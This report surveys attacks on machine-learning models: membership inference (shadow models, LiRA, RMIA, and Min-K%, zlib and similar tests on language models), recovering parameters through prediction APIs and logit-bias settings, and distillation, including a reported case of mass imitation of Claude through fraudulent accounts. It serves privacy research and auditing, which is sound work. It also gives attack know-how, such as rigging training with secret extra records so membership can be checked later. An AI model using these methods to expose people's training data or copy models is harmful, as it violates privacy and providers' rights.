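# Testing whether a record was in a model's training data by querying it, and how this differs from recovering its parameters or imitating its behaviour

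## What can someone who only queries a model see, and what might they try to learn?

Companies that train machine-learning models often keep them on their own servers and sell access. A customer sends an input through an application programming interface (API) and receives the model's reply. The customer isn't given the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or its training data, but the replies carry some information about both.

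Membership inference uses those replies to decide whether a particular record (a patient's row in a table, a photograph, a passage of text) was in the training data. The question came from genomics, where researchers had shown that published statistics about a pool of DNA can reveal whether a given person's genome is in it. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) asked the same question about models that customers can reach only through an API.

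Someone with the same access may instead want to recover the contents of the training data or the model's weights, or to build a second model that behaves like the original. These aims all start from the same kind of query, but they require different prior knowledge and very different numbers of queries. In each case, the model being queried is the *target model*. A record in its training data is a *member*, and any other record is a *non-member*.

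### How a model turns an input into a reply

A classifier gives each possible class a raw score, or *logit*, which can be any real number. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes and logits of 3.48 and 0, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.03. Adding the same constant to both logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so probabilities determine only the differences between logits. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

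A language model does the same thing with tokens (words or pieces of words) in place of classes. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the last steps. The network condenses the prompt into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final matrix converts that list into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary 32,000 tokens. Softmax then converts the logits into each token's probability of coming next.

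Choosing the token is a separate step. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which the software divides the logits by a setting called the temperature, discards all but the likeliest tokens, rescales what remains and draws one token at random. It then adds that token to the prompt and repeats the process. A user who sees only text sees the results of these draws, and has to repeat the query many times to estimate the probabilities behind them.

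Training uses these probabilities to calculate a *loss* for each record, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.97 means a loss of 0.03, while a probability of 0.03 means a loss of 3.5. For a passage of text, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in the passage. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) lists among the signals for testing membership. The training algorithm takes a small batch of training records, adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss on the batch, and repeats this with another batch.

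Each of those adjustments is made to reduce the model's loss on the training records, and other records benefit only as far as the patterns carry over to them. Members therefore tend to end up with lower loss than non-members, and most membership tests rely on that gap. The gap persists even with careful training. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs with the standard precautions against overfitting, which means fitting the training data better than fresh data of the same kind. The classifier was right on 92% of unseen photographs, and its accuracy on the training photographs was still 8 points higher. Overfitting is a common cause of this gap, though Shokri and colleagues note that it is not the only one.

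### The ladder of returned fields

To compute a loss, someone querying the model needs the correct label and the probability the model assigned to that label. The label usually comes with the record, but only some interfaces return the probability. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks a classifier's possible replies from a label alone up to a full set of logits, and the ranking carries over to language models with small changes.

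| Returned fields | From a classifier | From a language model | What the questioner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or text only | the top class | the generated text | the winning class, or one draw |
| Score of the output | the top class and its probability | the log-probability of each emitted token | how strongly the model favoured its own output |
| Top-k scores | the k likeliest classes with probabilities | the k likeliest tokens at each position, with log-probabilities | the loss, provided the correct answer is among the k |
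| All scores or logits | one number per class | one number per vocabulary token | the loss for any label or any continuation |

A log-probability is just the logarithm of a probability, and programmers shorten it to "logprob". *Score access* covers every rung above the lowest.

A membership test on a language model needs log-probabilities for the words of the record, so an API that returns them only for the words the model wrote is less useful than it looks. According to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, OpenAI's API used to return them for the tokens of the user's prompt as well, but the company removed the option. A tester with top-k logprobs can use a slower method, sending the record's opening, looking for the true next token among the k returned, adding it to the prompt and repeating. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, commercial APIs range from returning only text to returning log-probabilities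 for the twenty most likely tokens. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) treats text alone as the typical case.

A *logit bias* setting can increase what a given level of access reveals. It lets the user add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens before softmax. Suppose an API returns log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, and the user wants to learn about a token that ranks 9,000th. A large enough bias moves that token into the top five, so the API returns its log-probability along with that of the token that is normally most likely. Subtracting the second log-probability and the bias from the first gives the original gap between the two tokens' logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovers all the logits, up to an additive constant that softmax removes anyway.

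A caller can also observe response time. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lists latency among the things an interface exposes, alongside text and log-probabilities. Security researchers call this sort of leak a side channel, because the information comes from how the program runs and not from its output. Many analyses leave it out; Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, for instance, assume that the caller learns nothing from timing.

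### Four goals

| Goal | What the questioner already holds | What they want | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | the full record, usually with its correct label | a yes or no: member or non-member | correct verdicts on records of known status, with few false alarms |
| Training-data extraction | perhaps a fragment, such as the opening words | the content of training records | output that matches real training data |
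| Parameter recovery | inputs of their choosing, often the type of model | some or all weights, or the model's dimensions | numbers that agree with the target's, up to changes that no query can detect |
| Imitation | inputs typical of the task, and a model to train | similar behaviour | a copy that does the task as well, or gives the same answers |

Researchers define success at membership inference through a game, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues state as follows. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the questioner a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The questioner may query the model and draw other records from that source before guessing whether the record was in the training set. The fresh record must come from the same source because, if members and non-members differed in some visible way, such as their date, the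 questioner could win without querying the model.

Extraction means getting the model to generate text that belongs to a specified set of protected training text, as Liu and colleagues define it. Unlike in membership inference, the attacker has no coin flip to guess. Liu and colleagues prove that neither membership risk nor extraction risk bounds the other, so a model that scores low on membership tests may still reproduce its training data.

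Parameter recovery is described as "up to changes that no query can detect" because queries usually can't recover an exact copy of the weights. For example, a network might use the common ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling the weights and bias coming into one of its units and halving the weights going out leaves every output of the network the same. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that someone querying a model can at most find a network that behaves identically to it.

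Imitating a model's behaviour is a less demanding goal than recovering its parameters. Success can be measured by *accuracy*, which is how often the copy is right, or by *fidelity*, which is how often it agrees with the target, including where the target is wrong. A copy that corrects some of the target's errors gains accuracy but loses fidelity. The usual method is distillation, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one.

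The literature often calls both parameter recovery and imitation "model extraction". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reserves the term for extracting details of a model's architecture or parameters. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) applies it to distillation, which doesn't require learning any of the model's weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) also applies it to extracting training data and hidden prompts. To avoid confusion, this report uses *parameter recovery* for computing a model's weights or dimensions from its replies, and *imitation* for training another model on those replies.

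### One reply from a medical classifier

Suppose a hospital has trained a small model to predict whether a drug will help patients with a certain disease, using only records of patients who have that disease. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of ten measurements by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Someone has one man's measurements and knows that the drug helped him. They send the measurements to the model and get back a 0.97 probability that the drug will help.

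**Membership.** The reply of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03. A loss that low is expected if the man was in the training data, but also if his case is easy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues found that only 48% of photographs were members among the 1% on which their classifier had the lowest loss, and that none were members among the 1% with the highest loss. A reply of 0.03, which would mean a high loss, would therefore have been better evidence that the man was *not* in the data than 0.97 is that he was. To interpret the 0.97, the questioner needs to know what similar models that never saw this man would reply. If they would also give about 0.96, the reply is almost no evidence of membership, but if they would give 0.60, it is much stronger evidence. The questioner can train reference models to estimate this figure. Everyone in the training data has the disease, so learning that the man was a member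 would reveal his diagnosis, a risk that Shokri and colleagues illustrate with this kind of case.

The 0.97 is a different kind of disclosure because it is a prediction of the man's response to the drug, based on patterns across many patients. The model would make this prediction equally well for someone whose data the hospital never had.

**Training content.** The questioner typed in all ten measurements. The reply adds no measurements to these and contains nothing from any other patient's row.

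**Parameters.** The reply gives the questioner one equation in eleven unknowns, since the weighted sum of the man's measurements, plus the constant, must equal the logarithm of 0.97/0.03, which is 3.48. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, point out that for a logistic regression with d inputs, d + 1 random queries are enough to solve for all the parameters with high probability, so eleven would be enough here. If the hospital rounds to two decimals, the sum could lie anywhere between about 3.32 and 3.66. If it returned only "will help", the questioner would know only that the sum is above zero.

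**Behaviour.** Someone training a copy of the model could use the man's row and the number 0.97 as one training example. One example isn't enough, since a model that answers 0.97 for every patient would also match it. In this toy case, solving the eleven equations would recover the weights and so produce a perfect copy. But imitating a model doesn't generally recover its weights, because a copy can agree with the target on ordinary patients and have quite different weights.

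### How many queries

The *query budget* is the number of queries or tokens that the questioner can afford or is allowed. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues treat tokens and queries separately. The provider bills for tokens, while queries take time because most APIs limit how many a user may send in a given interval.

The number of queries needed varies widely between these goals. Some of Shokri and colleagues' methods query the target model only once per record, and most of the effort goes into gathering similar data and training other models. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to recover a logistic regression that they had trained on Amazon's service. At the minimum price Google then set for queries to its customers' models, $0.50 per thousand, 650 queries would have cost about 33 cents. Imitating a large language model can involve far more queries. Anthropic said that three AI laboratories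 distilling its Claude models had together conducted more than 16 million exchanges with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

A membership test usually produces a score, such as the negative of the loss, and calls a record a member if the score passes a threshold. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes this as the common blueprint of most such attacks. To measure a test, researchers run it on records whose status they know. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of members that it calls members, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. Here are invented counts for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members at two thresholds:

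| Threshold | Members called members | Non-members called members | TPR | FPR | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 52% |
| Loose | 600 | 400 | 60% | 40% | 60% |

The loose threshold does better in the last column, but a record flagged by the strict one is more likely to be a member. Of the records flagged, 50 out of 51 are members under the strict threshold, and only 6 in 10 under the loose one. The gap matters more when members are rare. Among 100,000 candidates of whom 1,000 are members, the strict threshold would flag 50 members and 99 non-members, and the loose one 600 members and 39,600 non-members. TPR and FPR are unchanged, but most of the records flagged are now non-members, even under the strict threshold.

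Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue for this reason that researchers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%. On their image classifier, a plain loss threshold judged membership correctly 60% of the time overall but had a TPR of zero at that FPR. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) uses a higher FPR of 5% and reports an average TPR of 42% on commercial language models, so its test flags on average 42 of every 100 members and 5 of every 100 non-members.

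Many papers summarise a test's performance across all thresholds with the *AUC*, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Much of the area comes from false positive rates too high for anyone to act on the result. A test that identified one member in a thousand with certainty and guessed about everyone else would take away the privacy of the people it identified, but its AUC would be barely above 0.5.

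## How does a membership test work when the model returns scores?

An attacker who can compute a record's loss must still decide how low it has to be to count as evidence of membership. In the hospital example, a probability of 0.97 for the patient meant little without knowing what similar models trained without his record would return. Researchers have found several ways to make this comparison, and their tests have become stronger as they have tailored it more closely to the individual record.

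### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues made the comparison by training their own models, which they called shadow models and later papers also call reference models. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and an equal number of other records, labels the replies "in" or "out", and trains an attack classifier to tell them apart. Its inputs are the full list of class probabilities and the record's correct label. To test a record, the attacker queries the target once and feeds the reply to the attack classifier.

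An attacker without suitable data can generate some by querying the target model. The attacker starts with a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the probability the model assigns to a chosen class. This takes many queries, and Shokri and colleagues warn that it may fail for inputs such as high-resolution photographs.

They used Google's and Amazon's services to train models on 10,000 shoppers' purchase records, then tried the attack on those models. In the median class, 94% of the records that the attack flagged for the Google model were members, compared with 74% for the Amazon model in its default setting. The attack missed hardly any members. Half of the records in these trials were members, so the figures imply that it also flagged about 6% of the non-members for the Google model and 35% for the Amazon model. Some of the other target models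 were badly overfitted. The two image classifiers with the most training data correctly classified only 60% and 20% of unseen photographs.

### One threshold for every record

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that needs much less computation and works almost as well. It queries the target once, computes the loss and calls the record a member if the loss is low. The crudest version calls a record a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. The TPR is then the model's accuracy on its training data, and the FPR is its accuracy on unseen data. A classifier that is right on all of its training photographs and 92% of unseen ones would give a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 92%.

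Yeom and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the *membership advantage*, which is 8 points here. They prove a more general result for any loss that can't exceed some bound B. An attacker who answers "non-member" with probability loss/B has an advantage of

(average loss on fresh records − average loss on training records) / B

The proof is short. The TPR is 1 minus the average of loss/B over members, and the FPR is 1 minus the same average over fresh records. Subtracting the FPR from the TPR gives the formula. Overfitting is therefore enough to give an attacker some advantage.

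Overfitting isn't necessary for a membership test to work, though. Yeom and colleagues also describe a rigged training procedure that adds a few extra records for each real one, using secret functions to choose their inputs and labels. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary data. Someone who knows the functions can compute the extra inputs for any candidate record, query the model with them and check whether it returns the secret labels. The method worked on deep image classifiers with little loss of accuracy.

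A single threshold also works poorly because records differ in difficulty. Suppose an easy photograph has a loss of about 0.05 when it is outside a model's training data and 0.03 when it is inside, while a hard photograph has losses of 3.0 and 2.4. A threshold of 1 flags the easy photograph whether or not it is a member, and never flags the hard one. Raising the threshold to 2.7 flags the hard photograph only when it is a member, but still flags the easy one when it is not.

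Carlini, Chien and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The photographs differed both in their loss when left out of training and in how far training on them lowered it, so no single loss cut-off suits them all.

### The likelihood ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), sets a separate standard for each record. It goes as follows:

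1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of the samples include the record and half don't.
2. Query every reference model with the record, which gives one set of "in" scores and one set of "out" scores.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each set by computing its mean and standard deviation.
4. Query the target with the record and work out how likely its score is under each distribution.
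5. Divide the "in" likelihood by the "out" likelihood, and call the record a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Take the hard photograph again, and suppose its "out" losses have a mean of 3.0, its "in" losses have a mean of 2.4, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The target's loss is 2.2. Because the standard deviations are equal, the constants in the two normal densities cancel:

ratio = exp(−(2.2 − 2.4)² / (2 × 0.5²)) / exp(−(2.2 − 3.0)² / (2 × 0.5²)) ≈ 0.92 / 0.28 ≈ 3.3

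A loss of 2.2 is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not. The loss is still high because the target gives the correct label a probability of only 0.11, and most single thresholds would have classified the photograph as a non-member.

However, a ratio of 3.3 is weak evidence. It raises the probability of membership from 50% to 77%, or from 1% to about 3% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member. Holding the FPR for this photograph to 0.1% would require a loss below about 1.46, where the ratio is about 20, but only 3% of models trained on the photograph would have a loss that low.

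LiRA uses a likelihood ratio because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. For any permitted false positive rate, thresholding this ratio catches the largest possible share of true cases. The guarantee holds only if the likelihoods are right, and LiRA has to estimate them. Losses don't follow a normal distribution, so Carlini and colleagues replace the loss with log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct label, which is approximately normally distributed. The fitted curve also lets the attacker estimate how often rare events happen. Counting how many of 128 "out" models score as well as the target can't measure the rate of an event that happens once in a thousand models.

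Adding the parts one at a time on CIFAR-10 shows how much each contributes:

| Version of the test | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each record | 1.7% |
| ... with the rescaled score | 1.9% |
| ... and fitted normal distributions | 5.6% |
| ... and 18 queries to the target per record | 8.4% |

Under the same conditions, Carlini and colleagues' version of the Shokri attack had a true-positive rate of 0.3%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and on which the model overfitted more, LiRA's rate was 27.6%, compared with 1.6% for the Shokri attack.

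The 18 queries in the last row are shifted and mirrored copies of the photograph, which help because the target trained on such copies too. Two queries already gave a TPR of 7.5%, and 162 did no better than 18. As with the Shokri attack, most of the computation therefore goes into training the reference models. The same batch of reference models can be used to test every record in a dataset if each record goes into a random half of the training sets. Even so, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, needed about 29 hours to train 256 small image classifiers, at about 7 minutes each.

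If a new record arrives after the batch is finished, the full attack needs new models trained on it. An *offline* version avoids this by using only "out" models and estimating how often their loss would be as low as the target's. In the example, the target's loss of 2.2 is 1.6 standard deviations below the "out" mean, and about 5.5% of "out" models would have a loss that low. Carlini and colleagues found that the offline version lowered the TPR only slightly, from 8.4% to 7.1%. Jebreel and Sánchez later measured a much larger gap, with 3.3% offline against 10.3% for the full attack.

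The reference models don't have to match the target's design exactly. When Carlini and colleagues attacked a downloaded CIFAR-10 classifier with reference models of a different size, the TPR fell only from 5% to 4%. Training the reference models on data that didn't overlap with the target's made no difference, but training them on data from a different source lowered the TPR.

### RMIA, a test that needs fewer models

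LiRA has to estimate the spread of scores for each record, and these estimates are unreliable when there are few reference models. *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) identifies this as the reason LiRA weakens in that case. Carlini and colleagues suggest using one shared spread for all records when there are fewer than 64 models.

*Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which scores a record by comparing it with other records. The attacker first divides the target model's probability for the record's correct label by the average probability from the reference models. If the target gives 0.60 and the reference models average 0.40, the ratio is 1.5. The attacker then computes the same ratio for many other records from the same population that were not in the training data. The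 candidate's membership score is the share of those records whose ratio it exceeds, optionally by a chosen margin. If its ratio is higher than those of 990 out of 1,000 records, the score is 0.99. With no margin, flagging only records that score at least 0.999 should give a false positive rate (FPR) of about 0.1%.

The comparison records take the place of many reference models. The attacker must also query the target on these records, but only once, because the same scores can be reused for every candidate. In one of Zarifzadeh and colleagues' trials, 2,500 comparison records worked nearly as well as 25,000.

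Their results on CIFAR-10 show where the method helps:

| Reference models | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 0.01% FPR | RMIA: AUC | RMIA: TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.69 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.4% | 0.71 | 2.9% |
| 254 | 0.72 | 3.4% | 0.72 | 4.3% |

With four reference models, LiRA even had the advantage that some of its models were trained on the candidate records, while none of RMIA's were. With 254, both tests had such models, and their results were close. Jebreel and Sánchez, drawing on other comparisons, write that the newer attacks don't beat LiRA once more than 128 reference models are available. The evidence for RMIA is strongest when the attacker has only a few reference models.

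Training even a few reference models can be too much for routine use. Before a model can leave, some secure research facilities require proof that it won't disclose sensitive information about people in its training data, and they may have many candidate models to check. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, count LiRA and RMIA among the most powerful tests but regard training reference models as the main obstacle to auditing on that scale.

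### How many flagged records are members?

When members are rare, even a strict test can flag mostly non-members, as the earlier example with 100,000 candidates showed. The share of flagged records that really are members is called the *precision*. It depends on the two error rates and on π, the share of members among the candidates:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a test has a TPR of 1% and an FPR of 0.1%, and half of the candidates are members, its precision is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0005), or about 91%. If only one in a hundred is a member, the precision falls to 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.00099), or about 9%. Restoring it to 91% would require cutting the FPR a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, without lowering the TPR. This is why papers on membership inference report very low FPRs.

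Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested an attack of the older kind on different mixes of members and non-members, changing only the mix. The attack's precision was 87% with five members for every non-member, 58% with equal numbers, and 21% with five non-members for every member. The FPR stayed at about 64% throughout. The 87% was only slightly better than the 83% that calling every record a member would have scored.

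Average accuracy hides this problem because it treats a missed member and a false alarm as equally bad. It can also rank attacks in the wrong order. In Carlini and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an attack that made confident guesses only about unusual records was right 53.5% of the time, less often than the plain loss threshold. But it had a TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.1%, where the loss threshold identified no members, so it would be far more useful for naming a few members with confidence.

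### LiRA under more realistic conditions

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that the usual evaluations of LiRA favour the attacker, in part because the target models are too confident on their training data. Evaluators also tend to make half of the candidates members and to set the threshold using the target's own members and non-members, whose status a real attacker wouldn't know.

They changed all of this together. They trained 256 models for each setup and let each take a turn as the target, with the other 255 as reference models. The attacker took the median of the thresholds that worked on those 255. The researchers then calculated precision for candidate pools in which 50%, 10% or 1% were members. They compared the original training recipe with one that had stronger precautions against overfitting, and with a third that also started from a model already trained on a large image collection.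 The CIFAR-10 results, with the attacker aiming for an FPR of 0.001%, were:

| Training recipe | Accuracy on unseen photographs | TPR | Precision, 50% members | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.6% | 3.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| Less overfitting | 94.1% | 0.22% | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.08% | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

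Each target model had about 25,000 training records, so the test identified roughly 1,000 of them under the first training recipe, 56 under the second and 21 under the third. The better-trained models leaked less and were more accurate.

With thresholds set on the target itself, precision was 100% in every row, but the evaluation guaranteed this result. An FPR of 0.001% among 25,000 non-members allows only a quarter of one false alarm, so the threshold has to sit above every non-member. Under the second recipe, which borrows thresholds from other models, the FPR averaged 0.033%, over thirty times the intended rate, though it varied enormously between targets. Part of the problem came from estimating a separate spread for each record. With one shared spread, the average FPR was 0.002%, and precision when 1% of records were members rose from 66.5% to 80.1%.

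Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the whole procedure twelve times with different random seeds. The test flagged 4,833 records in at least one run and only 367 in all twelve. The ranking of records was steadier. On average, 330 of the 500 most exposed records in one run were also among the 500 most exposed in another. They conclude that LiRA is better at ranking records by risk than at picking out a small, fixed list of vulnerable ones. A company that deploys one model still exposes whichever records that model reveals, even if other runs would reveal different ones.

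The study found that the attack still works against overconfident models. For a model trained with the original recipe, precision was still 94.7% when thresholds were realistic and 1% of the tested records were members. An owner who looked only at accuracy could have missed the danger, because the model was 99.9% accurate on its training photographs and 93.6% accurate on others. Its average loss, however, was 71 times higher on the others. Across 41 setups, a higher ratio between these two losses went with a higher true positive rate. All of the models were small or medium-sized classifiers, so the figures don't carry over directly to large language models, for which training hundreds of reference models is a much bigger undertaking.

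### Averages and individual records

Even the lower figures may be somewhat too high. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues point out in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) that evaluators usually draw every training set from one fixed pool of records. Because the sets overlap, the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would, and the "in" and "out" distributions look too narrow. When each set contains half of the pool, as in Jebreel and Sánchez's study, the variance from the choice of data is about half what it should be. If all the variance in the hard photograph's scores came from that choice, correcting for the overlap would lower the ratio from 3.3 to 1.8. The true correction is smaller, since some variance comes from randomness in training.

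A low average can also hide a high risk to a few people. Jälkö and colleagues cite a result from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* in which the TPR averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for the most exposed records, with the FPR held at 0.1% for each record separately. Unusual records tend to be the most exposed. When Carlini and colleagues added photographs with random wrong labels to a training set, these were far easier to detect than ordinary photographs, because a model is unlikely to predict a wrong label unless it was trained on it.

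To measure the risk to one person directly, an evaluator would need several thousand models trained without that person's record, because an FPR of 0.1% means only one false alarm per thousand such models. Most evaluators instead pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that this gives different records different false positive rates, even when the scores are LiRA's ratios. A ratio of 20 corresponded to an FPR of 0.1% for the hard photograph. For a photograph with an "in" mean of 1.0 and everything else the same, it would correspond to about 0.3%.

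## How well do membership tests work on large language models?

Running LiRA on a large language model would require pre-training many more models of a similar size, which almost nobody can afford, so most researchers have looked for tests that use only the target's own probabilities. When members and non-members come from the same source, these tests do little better than guessing on most of the text that a model is trained on only once during pre-training, the first and longest stage of its training. They do better on small datasets that the model was trained on several times, and on a few kinds of text, such as school mathematics problems.

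### Tests that need only token probabilities

In a passage x made up of tokens x₁, x₂ … xₙ, each token has its own loss:

ℓₜ = −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The simplest test averages these losses and calls the passage a member if the average is low:

loss(x) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) / n

This is Yeom and colleagues' threshold test applied to text. Like the original, it can mistake predictable text for training data. A list of consecutive numbers, for example, has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Most of the other tests try to correct for how predictable a passage is.

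The *zlib* test divides the loss by the size of the passage after compression with zlib, a common compression program:

zlib score(x) = loss(x) / compressed size of x

Repetitive text compresses well, so it needs a very low loss to be flagged as a likely member. Suppose a page of legal boilerplate has a loss of 1.0 and compresses to 300 bytes, while a news story has a loss of 2.0 and compresses to 700. Dividing loss by compressed size gives scores of 0.0033 and 0.0029, so the news story is the more likely member even though its loss is twice as high.

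The *neighbour* test makes slightly altered copies of the passage, for example by swapping a few words for plausible alternatives, and queries the model on each copy:

neighbour score(x) = loss(x) − average loss of the altered copies

Training on the exact wording should make the original noticeably easier for a model to predict than the copies, whereas an easy subject should make both about equally easy to predict.

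*Min-K%* ignores the tokens that the model predicts well:

Min-K%(x) = average of ℓₜ over the k% of tokens with the highest loss

Even an unfamiliar passage consists mostly of predictable words, and the effect of training shows up more clearly in the surprising ones, such as names and numbers. In a ten-token sentence, for example, a model might give eight tokens a probability of 0.9 and two a probability of 0.01. If training on the sentence raises those two probabilities to 0.05, the average loss falls from 1.0 to 0.7, but the Min-20% score, which averages the loss on only those two tokens, falls from 4.6 to 3.0.

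*Min-K%++* also adjusts for how uncertain the model is at each position. A probability of 0.05 is low if the model is almost sure of some other word, but high if it is hesitating between hundreds of words. The test therefore standardises each token's log-probability before averaging the lowest k%:

scoreₜ = (log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the probability-weighted mean and standard deviation of the model's log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position. Computing them requires the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary, whereas loss, zlib and Min-K% need only those of the passage's own tokens.

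*ReCaLL* puts some text that is known to be outside the training data in front of the passage and measures how the prediction changes:

ReCaLL(x) = log p(x | prefix) / log p(x)

Both logarithms are negative, so a ratio above 1 means the prefix made the passage harder to predict. If the prefix lowers the log-probability from −200 to −210, the ratio is 1.05. The idea is that an unfamiliar prefix disrupts the model's predictions more when the model has already learned the passage.

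*CAMIA*, short for context-aware membership inference attack, tracks the loss from token to token. *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs*, by the browser company Brave, whose researchers helped develop the method, gives the example of predicting "Potter" after "Harry". If the text has already mentioned Harry Potter several times, a low loss on "Potter" is weak evidence that the passage was in the training data. If "Harry" is the first word, a low loss is better evidence. CAMIA combines several statistics of the sequence ℓ₁ … ℓₙ, including how quickly the losses fall along the passage, and corrects for repetition. Testing 1,000 passages took about 38 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

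### Benchmarks that split by date

To evaluate these tests, researchers need passages that they know were or were not in a model's training data. Few developers publish that data, so the WikiMIA benchmark sorts passages by date. Its members are Wikipedia passages from before 2017, and its non-members are from after the start of 2023, too late to be in the tested models' training data. On benchmarks like this, several tests reached an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8.

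But articles from 2023 also cover new events and use new terms, so a model would find them harder to predict even if it had read none of the older articles either. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much this matters. They used Pythia, a family of research models trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They tested the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia passages from the Pile's training set, first against passages from the Pile's own test set and then against articles created from August 2023 onwards. The AUCs were:

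| Test | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Zlib | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Neighbour | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The last test subtracts the loss of an existing model, here the 3-billion-parameter StableLM, which takes less compute than training reference models. This test performed best overall, but most of the other models that Duan and colleagues tried as the reference worked poorly. A good reference model should have trained on text that is similar to the target's but doesn't overlap with it, and developers who all collect text from the web can hardly avoid overlap.

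A more direct check is to try to separate members from non-members without using the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this with a simple classifier trained on the word counts of WikiMIA passages. It identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far more than the best published membership test did. They concluded that these evaluations can't be trusted and that the tests may reveal no membership information.

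A date-based score is also of little use in practice. If an author wants to know whether a model trained on an essay from 2018, a threshold that separates texts written in 2016 from those written in 2023 will mostly show that the essay is old.

### Scores on matched text

Duan and colleagues released their comparison as a benchmark called MIMIR. It takes members from the Pile's training set and non-members from its test set, across seven kinds of text. On the Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile, no test had an AUC above 0.6 except on code from GitHub, where the zlib test reached 0.69 on the largest model.

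MIMIR also has versions that exclude non-members with too much text in common with the training data. One keeps a non-member only if at most 20% of its 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive tokens) occur in the training set. This raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.52 to 0.67 on Wikipedia and from 0.51 to 0.78 on medical papers. Duan and colleagues warn that the filter keeps non-members that are unusually unlike the training data, which creates a problem similar to the one with dates. Later papers have still used this version to rank tests. *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models* (2025), for example, reports results on it and calls it "challenging".

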